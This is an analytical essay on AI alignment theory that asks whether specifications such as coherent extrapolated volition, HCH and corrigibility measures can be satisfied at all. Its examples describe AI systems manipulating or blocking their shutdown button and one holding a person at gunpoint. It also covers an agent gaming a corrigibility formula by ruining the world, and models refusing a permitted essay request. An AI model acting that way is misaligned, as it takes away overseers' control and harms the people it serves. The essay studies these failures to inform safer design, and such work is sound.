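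A near-optimal agent may also do things the optimal agent never does. On a scale from 0 to 1, an action that reduces the agent's value from 1 to 0 lowers its average value by only 0.01 if the agent takes it 1% of the time. A proof that the ideal agent never blocks its button therefore doesn't rule out that an agent within 0.01 of optimal sometimes will.

Some of the ideal agent's properties are preserved better when it considers fewer hypotheses than when it makes errors in calculation. Veness and colleagues give a bound on prediction errors that holds for any weighted list of possible environments, whether it contains all programs or only suffix trees. If the true environment is on the list with a weight of 1/1,000, the expected sum of the squared errors is at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, however long the agent runs. The restricted agent keeps this guarantee if the true environment is on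 its list, but it may predict badly for ever in an environment that no model on its list describes well.

Properties that hold only in the limit are harder to use. A logical inductor's probabilities become consistent in the limit, but on a given day it may assign probability 0.7 to both a sentence and its negation, so an agent that acts on that day's probabilities can't rely on them to be consistent.

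A designer who wants a guarantee about an ideal agent to hold for a computable one should prove that the unwanted action is worse by a definite amount, not merely that it is no better. Nayebi's bounds for an assistant with imperfectly learned scores hold because the assistant's weights leave such a margin.

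## How often the check is skipped, and what this has cost

It is an open question how many alignment proposals come with a proof that something meets their conditions. Answering it would require listing the proposals and judging each one, since a few well-known failures don't show how common the problem is. Two neighbouring fields have similar counts, one of hardware specifications that passed a test without really undergoing it, and the other of requests to chatbots for which every answer tried seemed to break the company's own rules.

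### Hardware specifications that passed vacuously

Engineers can test a chip design with a model checker, a program that determines whether a specification holds in every possible run. Suppose the specification is that every request eventually receives a grant. If a design mistake prevents requests from ever arriving, the specification passes vacuously.

In the late 1990s, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumptions about the environment. However, *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. For example, a chip might have a feature switched off on purpose, and every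 specification about that feature would then pass vacuously.

The 20% figure can't be used as an estimate for AI alignment, because it describes first runs, before any corrections, and the specifications were exact enough for a program to test. But it shows that people who write precise specifications for a living often fail to notice when a condition never applies.

### Conflicts in a chatbot's written rules

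AI companies write documents that describe how their models should behave and use them in training. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for conflicts in these documents by generating requests that set two values against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

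The team started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and sampled 150,000 pairs. AI models wrote a request for each pair, plus two versions that each leaned towards a different value in the pair. After discarding failed attempts, the team had more than 410,000 requests.

Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. An AI grader scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the standard deviation of the models' scores measured their disagreement. A deviation of 1.5 counted as high, as when half of the models score 6 and the other half score 3. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced disagreement among most of the models.

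Zhang and colleagues then tested OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed public document of this kind that they found. Three AI judges read it and decided by majority vote whether answers from five OpenAI models complied. An answer failed if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one model failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
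| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues call a case a contradiction when every available response breaks some principle. In their example, giving the user certain information would violate a safety rule, and refusing would violate the rule to assume good intentions. They illustrate such contradictions but don't count them, so none of these percentages measures how often contradictions occur.

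When all five models fail, that is also weak evidence of a contradiction, because a different answer might have complied. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, which broke the rule to present any point of view. But the Model Spec had a similar example in which the model should write a requested business plan for a tobacco company without moral comment, so writing the essay may have complied.

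The results also depend heavily on the judges, who agreed with one another between 68% and 77% of the time. For the requests that most divided the OpenAI models, all five failed together in 9.7% of cases when a majority of judges had to find a failure, and in 49.4% when one judge was enough. Ordinary conversations would probably produce fewer joint failures, because the team wrote every request to force a trade-off.

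### Four constructs from alignment theory

The four constructs below are a selection, so they can't show how often the check is skipped. Each assumes that some ideal object exists.

Coherent extrapolated volition is what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed it as the goal of a superintelligent AI. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an adviser that the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined in terms of itself in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares introduced in 2017, needs logical counterfactuals, which are answers to what would follow if a computation had a different output from its real one. The fourth example is a formal measure of corrigibility by Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

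| Construct | What has to exist | What its author said about that | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition (2004) | A way to extrapolate people's wishes that leaves enough agreement to act on | Some of the unsolved problems might be impossible or ill-defined | Nobody has proved or refuted it. In 2023 Yudkowsky rejected one way of combining the wishes |
| HCH (2016, reposted 2018) | An adviser that answers as a person would who could consult that same adviser | Easy to define precisely, but only approximations are achievable | After the reposting, Christiano agreed that some versions have many solutions |
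| Logical counterfactuals (2017) | A sensible answer to a supposition that contradicts mathematics | No general theory yet | In 2024 Harms still knew of no theory of counterfactuals that seemed coherent and complete |
| Harms's measure (2024) | An agent that scores highest on the measure and is also corrigible | The formula was certainly wrong somewhere | Harms found a catastrophic flaw and withdrew it in 2025 |

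### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky named two ways a person's extrapolated wishes could fail to give an answer. They could be unpredictable, which he called "spread", or they could conflict, which he called "muddle". An example of muddle is someone who wouldn't want a banana after getting one but would complain indignantly about not getting one. No outcome satisfies this person, just as no prediction is correct about an agent that hears the prediction and does the opposite.

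Yudkowsky didn't assume that such cases would be rare. He says the AI must not guess when the confusion is too great, and that the attempt has to "fail visibly and safely" if humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all. In a remark quoted in Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he explains that "coherent" means the AI should act only where people's wishes agree, not that they will agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of an AI that protects people from destruction, which nearly everyone would agree on, but doesn't interfere with their choice of pizza toppings.

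This makes the proposal much easier to satisfy. If people's extrapolated wishes agreed on nothing, an AI that did nothing would comply, but this would show only that the proposal can be satisfied trivially. The important question is therefore how much those wishes would agree, and writers differ on this. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, asks whether idealised advisers could still rank the same options differently, and how to combine their rankings if so. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) denies that human ethics rests on a shared core. *Positive Alignment* (2026) works towards human flourishing without assuming that it leads to one coherent endpoint. These works give reasons to doubt that there would be much agreement, but none of them proves that there would be none.

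The definition has another problem that more agreement wouldn't solve. The AI has to predict a future in which its own decisions will be among the main influences, and Yudkowsky was still considering how to avoid an infinite regress here. Different starting definitions of volition might also lead to different final ones, each endorsing itself. This is again the problem of many fixed points, with no agreed rule for choosing one.

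Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model" is one candidate for combining people's wishes, in which delegates for different moral views bargain. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, co-written by crazy88, suggests that a version of extrapolated volition based on this model may escape the standard objections to defining value by what an ideal adviser would want. But Thomas Cederborg has since pointed out a flaw in the model's starting point, the rule that a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator if the bargaining fails.

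Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else. The other 99% value that outcome at −100 and rule by any other dictator at +1. If failed bargaining means that a dictator is picked at random, it is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them. They would do better to give up all their resources in exchange for an outcome no worse than 0. In a 2023 note on Arbital's page, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the starting point. The flaw affects extrapolated volition only under some methods of combining wishes.

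Arbital advises rethinking a definition that produces no agreement anywhere. It also warns that if a project went through a dozen definitions until one gave acceptable answers, that one would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

### HCH

In Christiano's definition, a person called Hugh can put questions to a machine. The machine answers each one exactly as Hugh would if he had that machine. Whether such a machine is possible depends on how Hugh uses it:

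- If Hugh answers easy questions himself and splits hard ones into smaller ones, there is exactly one solution. To add up eight numbers, he asks for the totals of two groups of four, and the machine's Hugh asks for totals of two.
- If Hugh passes every question on unchanged and repeats the reply, any answer at all is consistent.
- If Hugh passes on a yes-or-no question and then contradicts the reply, no fixed answer is consistent.

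The commenter cousin_it raised a more worrying form of the second problem. HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano replied that HCH isn't uniquely defined when the chain of questions never ends, and that someone would have to rule out a bad solution.

A version with a limited number of levels avoids this, because the people at the bottom must answer alone. With ten levels, ten questions per person and a day for each person to think, it would take about 1.1 billion days of work. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, but noted that most people were less optimistic. The open question for this version is how good its answers would be.

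### Logical counterfactuals

Under functional decision theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the computation it runs. If an exact copy of the agent runs the same computation, the copy's choice changes with the agent's.

Suppose the agent's program outputs A. To evaluate B, the agent has to ask what would happen if the program output B, which is mathematically impossible. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the agent could conclude both that B would make it rich and that B would ruin it. In worked examples, theorists avoid this problem by stipulating which other facts change along with the output. This satisfies the theory in those examples but doesn't provide a rule for new cases.

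The same gap affects the correction term in the shutdown problem, which depends on what the agent would have earned if nobody had pressed the button. Harms describes an agent that holds a person at gunpoint. If the agent can prove that this person will press the button, then "nobody presses" contradicts what it has proved, and from that contradiction it could derive that it would have made any number of paperclips. Harms thought the agent was more likely to fail in a less literal way, by drawing strange conclusions from very strange suppositions.

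### Harms's measure of corrigibility

Harms wanted an AI that gives power to the person it serves. Roughly, people have power if the world turns out better by their values when their orders express those values than when their orders express some other values. In a simplified form, the measure is

power = average over v and w of [v(f(w, v)) − v(f(w, w))].

Here v and w are values drawn at random from a fixed list, and f(w, o) is what the AI brings about when the person's real values are w and their order expresses o. The AI can influence f.

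Suppose people want either tea or coffee, with equal probability. Getting the drink they want is worth 1 to them, getting the other is worth 0, and a ruined world is worth −100. Compare an AI that always serves what the person orders with one that ruins the world whenever the order matches what the person really wants:

| AI | Score if v and w are the same | Score if they differ | Average power |
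|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| Ruins the world when order and wish match | 0 | 1 − (−100) = 101 | 50.5 |

The second AI scores far higher because the measure subtracts the value of the ruined world. When v and w are the same, the two terms cancel, so the ruin doesn't lower the AI's score. In real use, people nearly always order what they want, so this AI would ruin the world almost every time.

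The flaw shows up only when one looks at the agent that maximises this formula, so a proof that such an agent exists wouldn't have exposed it. Harms had noticed in 2024 that the subtracted term might reward making outcomes worse, but wasn't sure how much to worry. Harms saw the full problem only when working through a toy example that another researcher had asked about.

### How long conflicts went unnoticed

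The longest documented delay is four decades, between the appearance of Gödel's axioms and the discovery that they contradict one another. Eight years passed between the 2015 conditions for shutdown and Audere's proof that they can't be satisfied under one reading. The 2016 claim about the grain of truth problem stood for most of a decade before Wyeth and colleagues corrected it. Harms's flaw took a little over a year to find.

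These delays cover only problems that somebody eventually found, so they don't show how long a typical one lasts. Not every year of delay was a year of wasted work, either. Soares and colleagues had said in 2015 that they knew of no solution, so their readers were warned. We can only guess how much effort a prompt check would have saved in any of these cases.

### Conclusions that researchers withdrew

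Harms's case is the clearest. Harms discarded the formula except as a cautionary tale, added warnings to the original essays and apologised to anyone they had misled. No other reader seemed to have noticed the problem, although few had examined the mathematics closely. Harms withdrew the mathematics and some of the optimism about fixing mistakes along the way, but still thinks that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal.

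The other corrections affected less of the original work. The main theorem of the 2016 grain of truth paper still held, and Yudkowsky gave up only one starting point for bargaining. The correction to Gödel's argument had very little effect, because most later work already used Scott's consistent version. None of these cases involved a deployed AI system.

The stress test is closer to practice, since companies train models on the documents it examined. Zhang and colleagues suggest that unclear rules produce inconsistent training signals, which make models behave differently from one another. They found that disagreement between models correlates with rule-breaking. But they didn't train models on corrected rules to see whether the disagreement went away, so this effect is plausible but not documented.

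### Designs shaped by an unnecessary condition

Completeness is the condition that alignment researchers could most plausibly have dropped sooner. The usual argument for completeness is a "money pump". Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A and doesn't rank B against either. It might trade A+ for B and then B for A, ending up with something worse than it started with.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reviews a reply by Thornley, which Petersen formalized. The agent can refuse any option it likes less than one it has already turned down, so after giving up A+, it would keep B and never accept A. The paper adds that writers on alignment have often overrated the arguments for completeness.

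So there is good evidence that the field relied on a doubtful condition, and Thornley's theorems show that the condition makes the shutdown problem harder. It is harder to establish whether relying on it delayed better designs, since Soares and colleagues already suspected that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation. Giving up completeness can also reduce performance, because neutral agents can achieve much less when longer runs are worth more. A designer who wants high performance therefore has a reason to keep completeness, even if rationality does not require it.

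### Impossible lists that proved useful

Some of the best results in neighbouring fields came from conditions that nothing can meet. In economics, Kenneth Arrow asked for a rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* sets out, the rule should:

- handle any coherent individual preferences;
- respect unanimous preferences;
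- not let one person's strict preferences always decide;
- compare two options using only people's preferences between those two.

Except in the simplest cases, no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails when three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

Anyone who wants to combine idealised wishes can use Arrow's theorem. Its conditions consider only how people rank options, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity to be able to outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60%. The theorem doesn't cover rules that measure the strength of wishes, but such rules need a way to compare strength between people.

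Impossibility results in alignment theory have been useful in the same way. The Löbian obstacle led to the agents that reason about κ, and the failure of exact self-knowledge led to the weaker condition that Christiano and others proved satisfiable. Proving the conflict was the useful step in both cases, and researchers could do it only because somebody had stated the conditions exactly. Nobody has yet stated extrapolated volition precisely enough to refute, 22 years after it was proposed.

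## When to demand an existence proof

Some researchers want a proof that a specification can be satisfied before anyone reasons from it, while others expect to learn from specifications that fail.

### Existence first

Mathematicians became stricter about existence proofs in the nineteenth century, partly because of a problem about heat. If we fix the temperature at every point on the edge of a metal plate, the temperature inside settles into the pattern with the smallest total squared slope. Much of Bernhard Riemann's work on complex functions relied on the assumption that such a pattern exists. He called this assumption Dirichlet's principle, after his teacher. Since the total can't fall below 0, it seemed obvious that some pattern must have the smallest total.

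In 1870 Weierstrass published a similar problem that has no solution. Consider smooth curves y that run from height −1 at x = −1 to height 1 at x = 1, and let the cost of a curve be

∫ x²(y′)² dx, from x = −1 to x = 1.

A curve that does all its climbing between −ε and ε has a slope of 1/ε there and a score of 2ε/3. We can round off its two corners while changing the score as little as we like, so curves can score as close to 0 as we like. But a curve that scored exactly 0 would have to be flat everywhere and could never climb, so no curve has the lowest score.

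Around 1900 David Hilbert proved that Dirichlet's principle holds under suitable conditions. By then other mathematicians had proved many of Riemann's results again by different methods. The criticism overturned few conclusions, but it led mathematicians to find out when they hold.

Economics has a similar history. In the 1870s Léon Walras described an economy in which prices make supply equal demand in every market at once, and supported the idea by noting that his model had as many equations as unknowns. That doesn't guarantee a solution, because x² = −1 is one equation with one unknown and has no real solution. In 1954 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that such prices exist, using a fixed-point theorem related to Kakutani's.

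Their proof also made the necessary conditions explicit. One of them rules out large set-up costs. Suppose a firm pays 100 to start production and 1 for each unit, and takes the market price as given. At a price of 1 or less, it produces nothing. At any higher price, it can earn more by producing more, so it wants to produce without limit. If customers want some finite quantity, no price makes supply equal demand.

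The proof didn't show that real markets reach these prices. In 1960 Herbert Scarf described economies in which an equilibrium exists but the usual process of raising and lowering prices circles around it forever. Likewise, an existence proof for an ideal AI doesn't show that training would find it.

### Conditions, a proof and a training method

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes "constructive decision theory", the study of how we want artificial agents to behave and how to create agents that behave that way. Thornley starts with conditions on an agent's preferences, and expects a solution to the shutdown problem to combine these with a proof that they make the agent accept shutdown and a method of training agents to meet them.

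On this approach, a conflict between conditions is useful information. Designers can use Thornley's impossibility theorems as a list of assumptions to reconsider. The theorems also limit how confident a designer can be that an agent won't manipulate its shutdown button. A designer who is only 30% sure that the agent violates at least one of a theorem's conditions can be at most 30% sure that it won't manipulate the button.

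Thornley later asked whether agents with preferences only between runs of the same length are possible, trainable and maintainable. To show that they are possible, Thornley describes a person who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always takes mint with chips over mint. The comparison is imperfect because adding raisins to the mint would make this person prefer pistachio, whereas the agent's lack of preference between lengths has to persist through any change to the runs, however large. Thornley sees no reason why it couldn't, and the partial ranking of four runs in the first section extends to any number of runs with any scores.

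The other two questions are about engineering. For training, Thornley relies on the method that became DReST. A trained agent might later fill the gaps in its preferences to protect itself from money pumps, but Thornley replies that it can avoid them by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to the plan irrational, but a designer only needs it to be possible.

Thornley's order of work lets people explore a specification before they know whether anything satisfies it. The danger is that others will rely on the conditions before anyone has finished the rest of the work.

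### Unlimited computing power first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explained in 2015 that it chose problems by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. One example was programming a computer to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. MIRI said nobody knew how to write that program, even for a computer the size of Jupiter.

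AIXI's method would work if a sealed, indestructible box gave the agent a score, because the agent could test every hypothesis by comparing its predicted scores with the actual ones. But an agent whose goal is diamond has to identify the carbon atoms in its hypotheses, and keep recognising them after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons.

MIRI's main precedent is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, since no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. No computer could run it, but it was an existence proof that refuted Poe. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion 47 years later, using several further ideas. If people had accepted only a program they could run, they would have waited decades for an answer to Poe.

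Unlimited computing power also makes it easy to solve the wrong problem. *Unbounded analysis* discusses an agent that must decide whether to trust its successor. With enough computing power, the agent could simulate the successor exactly and check everything it does. But the agent must then be larger than its successor, so this can't explain how an agent could trust a more capable one. *Unbounded analysis* advises stating exactly what is wrong with such a solution and adding a condition that rules it out. Here, the condition is that the agent must be able to approve a successor without knowing its exact actions. The Löbian obstacle appears once that condition is added.

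Theorists can also hide the difficulty in a symbol. A formula for an agent's expected utility might include a term for "all the effects of damaging its own hardware" without a way to calculate it. *Unbounded analysis* suggests checking whether one could write the whole program for an imaginary computer of unlimited size. This check takes little effort and doesn't require running the program.

### An algorithm for every condition

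In 2018, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy set out a learning-theoretic programme that aims to find, for each condition, an algorithm that provably meets it. Many of the conditions limit an agent's regret, the difference between what it achieves and what it could have achieved by following the best policy from the start. A typical condition requires regret to become small in every environment of some class.

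Suppose an agent faces two doors and can't tell which is which. One leads to work worth 1, and the other is a trap that destroys the agent and is worth 0. If the agent opens the left door with probability p, its regret is p if the trap is on the left and 1 − p if it is on the right. At least one of these is ½ or more, so no algorithm has low regret in both environments.

In work published in 2019, Kosoy responded by changing the setting so that the agent may hand some of its decisions to an adviser who knows how to avoid traps. In the example, the agent lets the adviser open the first door and then works normally. Kosoy proved a regret bound for a more general setting of this kind, with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses.

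Proving the bound for the algorithm also proves that the condition can be satisfied, because the algorithm satisfies it. Kosoy's approach therefore protects better against vacuous theorems than the other three. However, each condition needs an exact definition and a proof before anyone can build on it, and theorists may be drawn to conditions that are easy to prove things about. The guarantee also depends on the setting, so a designer who uses the 2019 result needs an adviser who actually avoids traps.

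### Could an aligned superintelligence exist?

The most ambitious specification in the field is for an AI that is far more capable than people and reliably good for them. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, complains that researchers working on how to control such systems assume the problem can be solved, although nobody has published a proof or even a rigorous argument that it can. Yampolskiy says computer scientists normally make sure a problem can be solved before investing in it.

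That overstates the custom. Researchers spent decades looking for a provably fast and exact test for prime numbers without first proving that one existed. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published such a test in 2002. But Yampolskiy is right that working on a problem doesn't show it has a solution.

Yampolskiy argues that people can't fully control advanced AI. His standard for control is strict, since it covers superintelligent systems that improve themselves and allows no partial safety. Some versions of control fail for purely logical reasons. Yampolskiy notes that a machine that follows orders precisely would run into paradoxical ones. A simple example is "disobey this order". No machine can obey every possible order, but a designer can exempt the paradoxical ones.

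Yampolskiy also quotes Yudkowsky's reply to people who declare friendly AI impossible. Their claim covers every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky adds that human beings are minds, and some are nice. Nice people show that a mind can be kind, but they aren't superintelligent, so they satisfy only part of the specification.

### Impossibility results that leave room for a witness

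Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that alignment rests on a logical contradiction and offers five supporting results. Three of them would leave room for a safe policy even if they were all correct:

- **Safe policies have measure zero.** A randomly chosen policy would then have no chance of being safe, but one could still exist. A dart thrown at random has probability 0 of hitting the exact centre of the board, and the board still has a centre.
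- **Verifying safety is coNP-complete.** This makes it hard to check an arbitrary policy. A designer may still be able to prove that one particular policy is safe.
- **Rare disasters can't supply abundant training data.** This limits what an AI can learn from examples of disasters, but designers can also use rules, proofs or simulations.

Yao's fourth result, that safety rules contain more information than any feasible network can store, is more relevant to whether a safe system can exist. Whether this result holds depends on how many separate rules safety requires. An agent that stops whenever a situation is unfamiliar may need far fewer rules than one that must always act well. The fifth result, that training for capability works against safety, is about whether training can produce a safe system.

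Another argument uses the limits of computation. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines an alignment property as a set of functions that programs can compute. The property is non-trivial if at least one such function has it and at least one lacks it. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given non-trivial property.

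This theorem assumes that at least one program is aligned. If none were, an algorithm that always answered "not aligned" would be a perfect verifier. So one can't use the theorem to argue that aligned programs don't exist.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) similarly concludes that although no general test for alignment works for every AI, developers could still build a particular AI together with a proof that it is aligned. It recommends AI models that always halt, so that a computer can check their properties. That works if the model has finitely many possible inputs, but with infinitely many, even programs that always halt can have properties that no algorithm can check in general.

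### A table of good decisions

A non-constructive argument from 2024 tries to show that aligned superintelligence is possible. Suppose a group of human advisers could bring about a good outcome by responding correctly to each situation. If the physical world allows only finitely many situations, a table could in principle list the right response to each one. A machine that looked up its responses in this table would bring about the same outcome, so an AI that achieves it is possible, even though we don't know how to find the table.

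Critics object that the argument doesn't show that the table is superintelligent. The argument's defender answers that any computation that achieves the best possible outcome should count as a superintelligence. But defining superintelligence by its outcome assumes what the argument was supposed to show. If superintelligence instead means outperforming people at everything, a table that copies their decisions doesn't qualify.

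A function can exist mathematically without any physical object that computes it. If a region of space can be in N different states, there are 2ᴺ ways to assign "yes" or "no" to those states. Because 2ᴺ is larger than N, the region can't contain a separate machine for each assignment.

A simpler argument is that a very capable AI should also be very good at holding back, so some superintelligence could avoid disaster by hardly acting. This counters the claim that every superintelligence must cause a catastrophe. But an AI that hardly acts is a degenerate witness, because people who want to build a superintelligence want it to be useful.

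### Approximately aligned government

*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) gives an existence theorem with a precise definition of alignment. Each person assigns a utility to each state of society, and a formula such as the average combines these into social welfare. An agent is aligned if it always maximises expected future welfare, with later welfare discounted by a factor γ at each step. A policy is approximately aligned if its expected welfare is within ε of the best possible, whatever state society is in.

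Existence is easy to prove under this definition because welfare has an upper limit, so some policies always come within ε of the best achievable level. The theorem also shows that a program can find such policies using an imperfect model of society and the opinions of a sample of people.

The model must be very accurate. Its error, measured by a quantity called Kullback–Leibler divergence, must stay below

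ε²(1 − γ)⁶ / (8ΔU²)

for every action in every state, where ΔU is the difference between the highest and lowest possible utility. Suppose ΔU is 1 and γ is 0.9, so that total welfare can vary by 10, and we accept a loss of 1. The limit is then 0.000000125. This means that the model's probability for any event at the next step can be wrong by at most 0.025 percentage points.

The program is also far too slow. With these numbers, the theorem's settings require it to look at least 64 steps ahead and sample more than 50 billion possible next states for each action at every step, so it would have to examine more than 10⁶⁰⁰ possible futures. In terms of the levels of existence, the policy is computable but not practical to run.

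The theorem also assumes that the population and its preferences never change, that the agent has finitely many actions, and that people can judge entire states of society. It excludes the rule that judges a society by its worst-off member, since a sample might miss that person. Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that such policies could be a primary tool for social decisions, because any realistic model would limit their accuracy.

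One proposal is a filter that blocks another AI system's action unless calculations show that society will probably still be able to reach a chosen level of welfare afterwards. If the model used in those calculations is poor, the filter may block everything. An AI that never acts satisfies the definition of safety vacuously, because the definition restricts only the actions it might take.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's theorem goes further than the table because it specifies a policy and the conditions under which that policy works. But it assumes away changing values and most of the difficulty of predicting society. The arguments here don't settle whether a useful superintelligence can be aligned in the ordinary sense of the word.

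### Objections to the demand

The table of good decisions illustrates one complaint about existence proofs, that weak ones are easy to give and establish little. A weak proof can still be useful if people examine its witness. Anyone who dislikes the table, or the superintelligence that does nothing, can say what it lacks and add that to the specification. If even a trivial witness is hard to find, the conditions may conflict.

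Demanding an existence proof can be premature. Mathematicians would have lost good work if they had ignored Riemann's results until Hilbert justified the assumption behind them, and so would game theorists if they had ignored Harsanyi's types until someone proved that they exist. A theorist can avoid this delay by adding the condition "if such an agent exists" to the conclusion. The result can then guide further research, but nobody should use it as evidence about a real system until the condition is met.

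The hardest cases are concepts that nobody has defined precisely. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in the year 2000. Its makers could reasonably have called it aligned. If transformers later caused severe harm, someone who judged alignment by consequences would have to call the same AI misaligned. Großmann therefore argues that we should judge an AI against a target fixed in advance. Choosing that target is also difficult, because people disagree about values and their values change over time, and AI may influence those changes.

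No one can prove that an agent meets a condition whose meaning is still unsettled. But one can replace it with a narrower condition, prove that an agent can meet that one, and say what the replacement leaves out. Großmann accepts that AI can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. The replacement may be wrong, but other people can see what it is and criticise it. Deriving theorems from the vague condition would hide any disagreement about what it means.

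### A protocol

How much proof to demand should depend on what people will do with the result.

An exploratory post needs only a brief attempt to find a witness. The author should look, in a very small setting, for one agent that meets the conditions and one that doesn't. If the search fails, the author should say so and present any conclusions as conditional. Publishing a list of conditions that may conflict is fine if readers know that they may.

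The author of a theorem about ideal agents should also prove that a non-degenerate agent meets its assumptions, and should say whether this witness is a mathematical structure, a computable policy or a program that someone could run. If the theorem is an impossibility result, the author should instead look, for each condition, for a witness that meets all the others. AI has made formal proofs much easier to produce, so authors should also have a proof assistant check these witnesses whenever the conditions are precise enough.

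A claim used to justify deployment needs evidence about the system people will use, so showing that some other safe agent exists isn't enough. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that safety researchers have to show what a system can't be made to do, and argues that safety claims should survive severe tests. If a system scores 99.9%, the 0.1% of cases it failed matter more than the score, because at a million actions a day that rate would mean 1,000 failures.

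Even 3,000 independent tests without a failure would only give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and only if the tests resemble real use. Attackers deliberately choose unusual inputs, so developers have to search for failures as well as sample typical cases. If the argument for safety includes a proof, developers must also check its assumptions against the real system and its surroundings. If several systems will operate together, developers should test them together, since Großmann warns that individually aligned systems can still form harmful groups. A developer who can't provide this evidence should restrict what the system can do and base the safety case on those restrictions.
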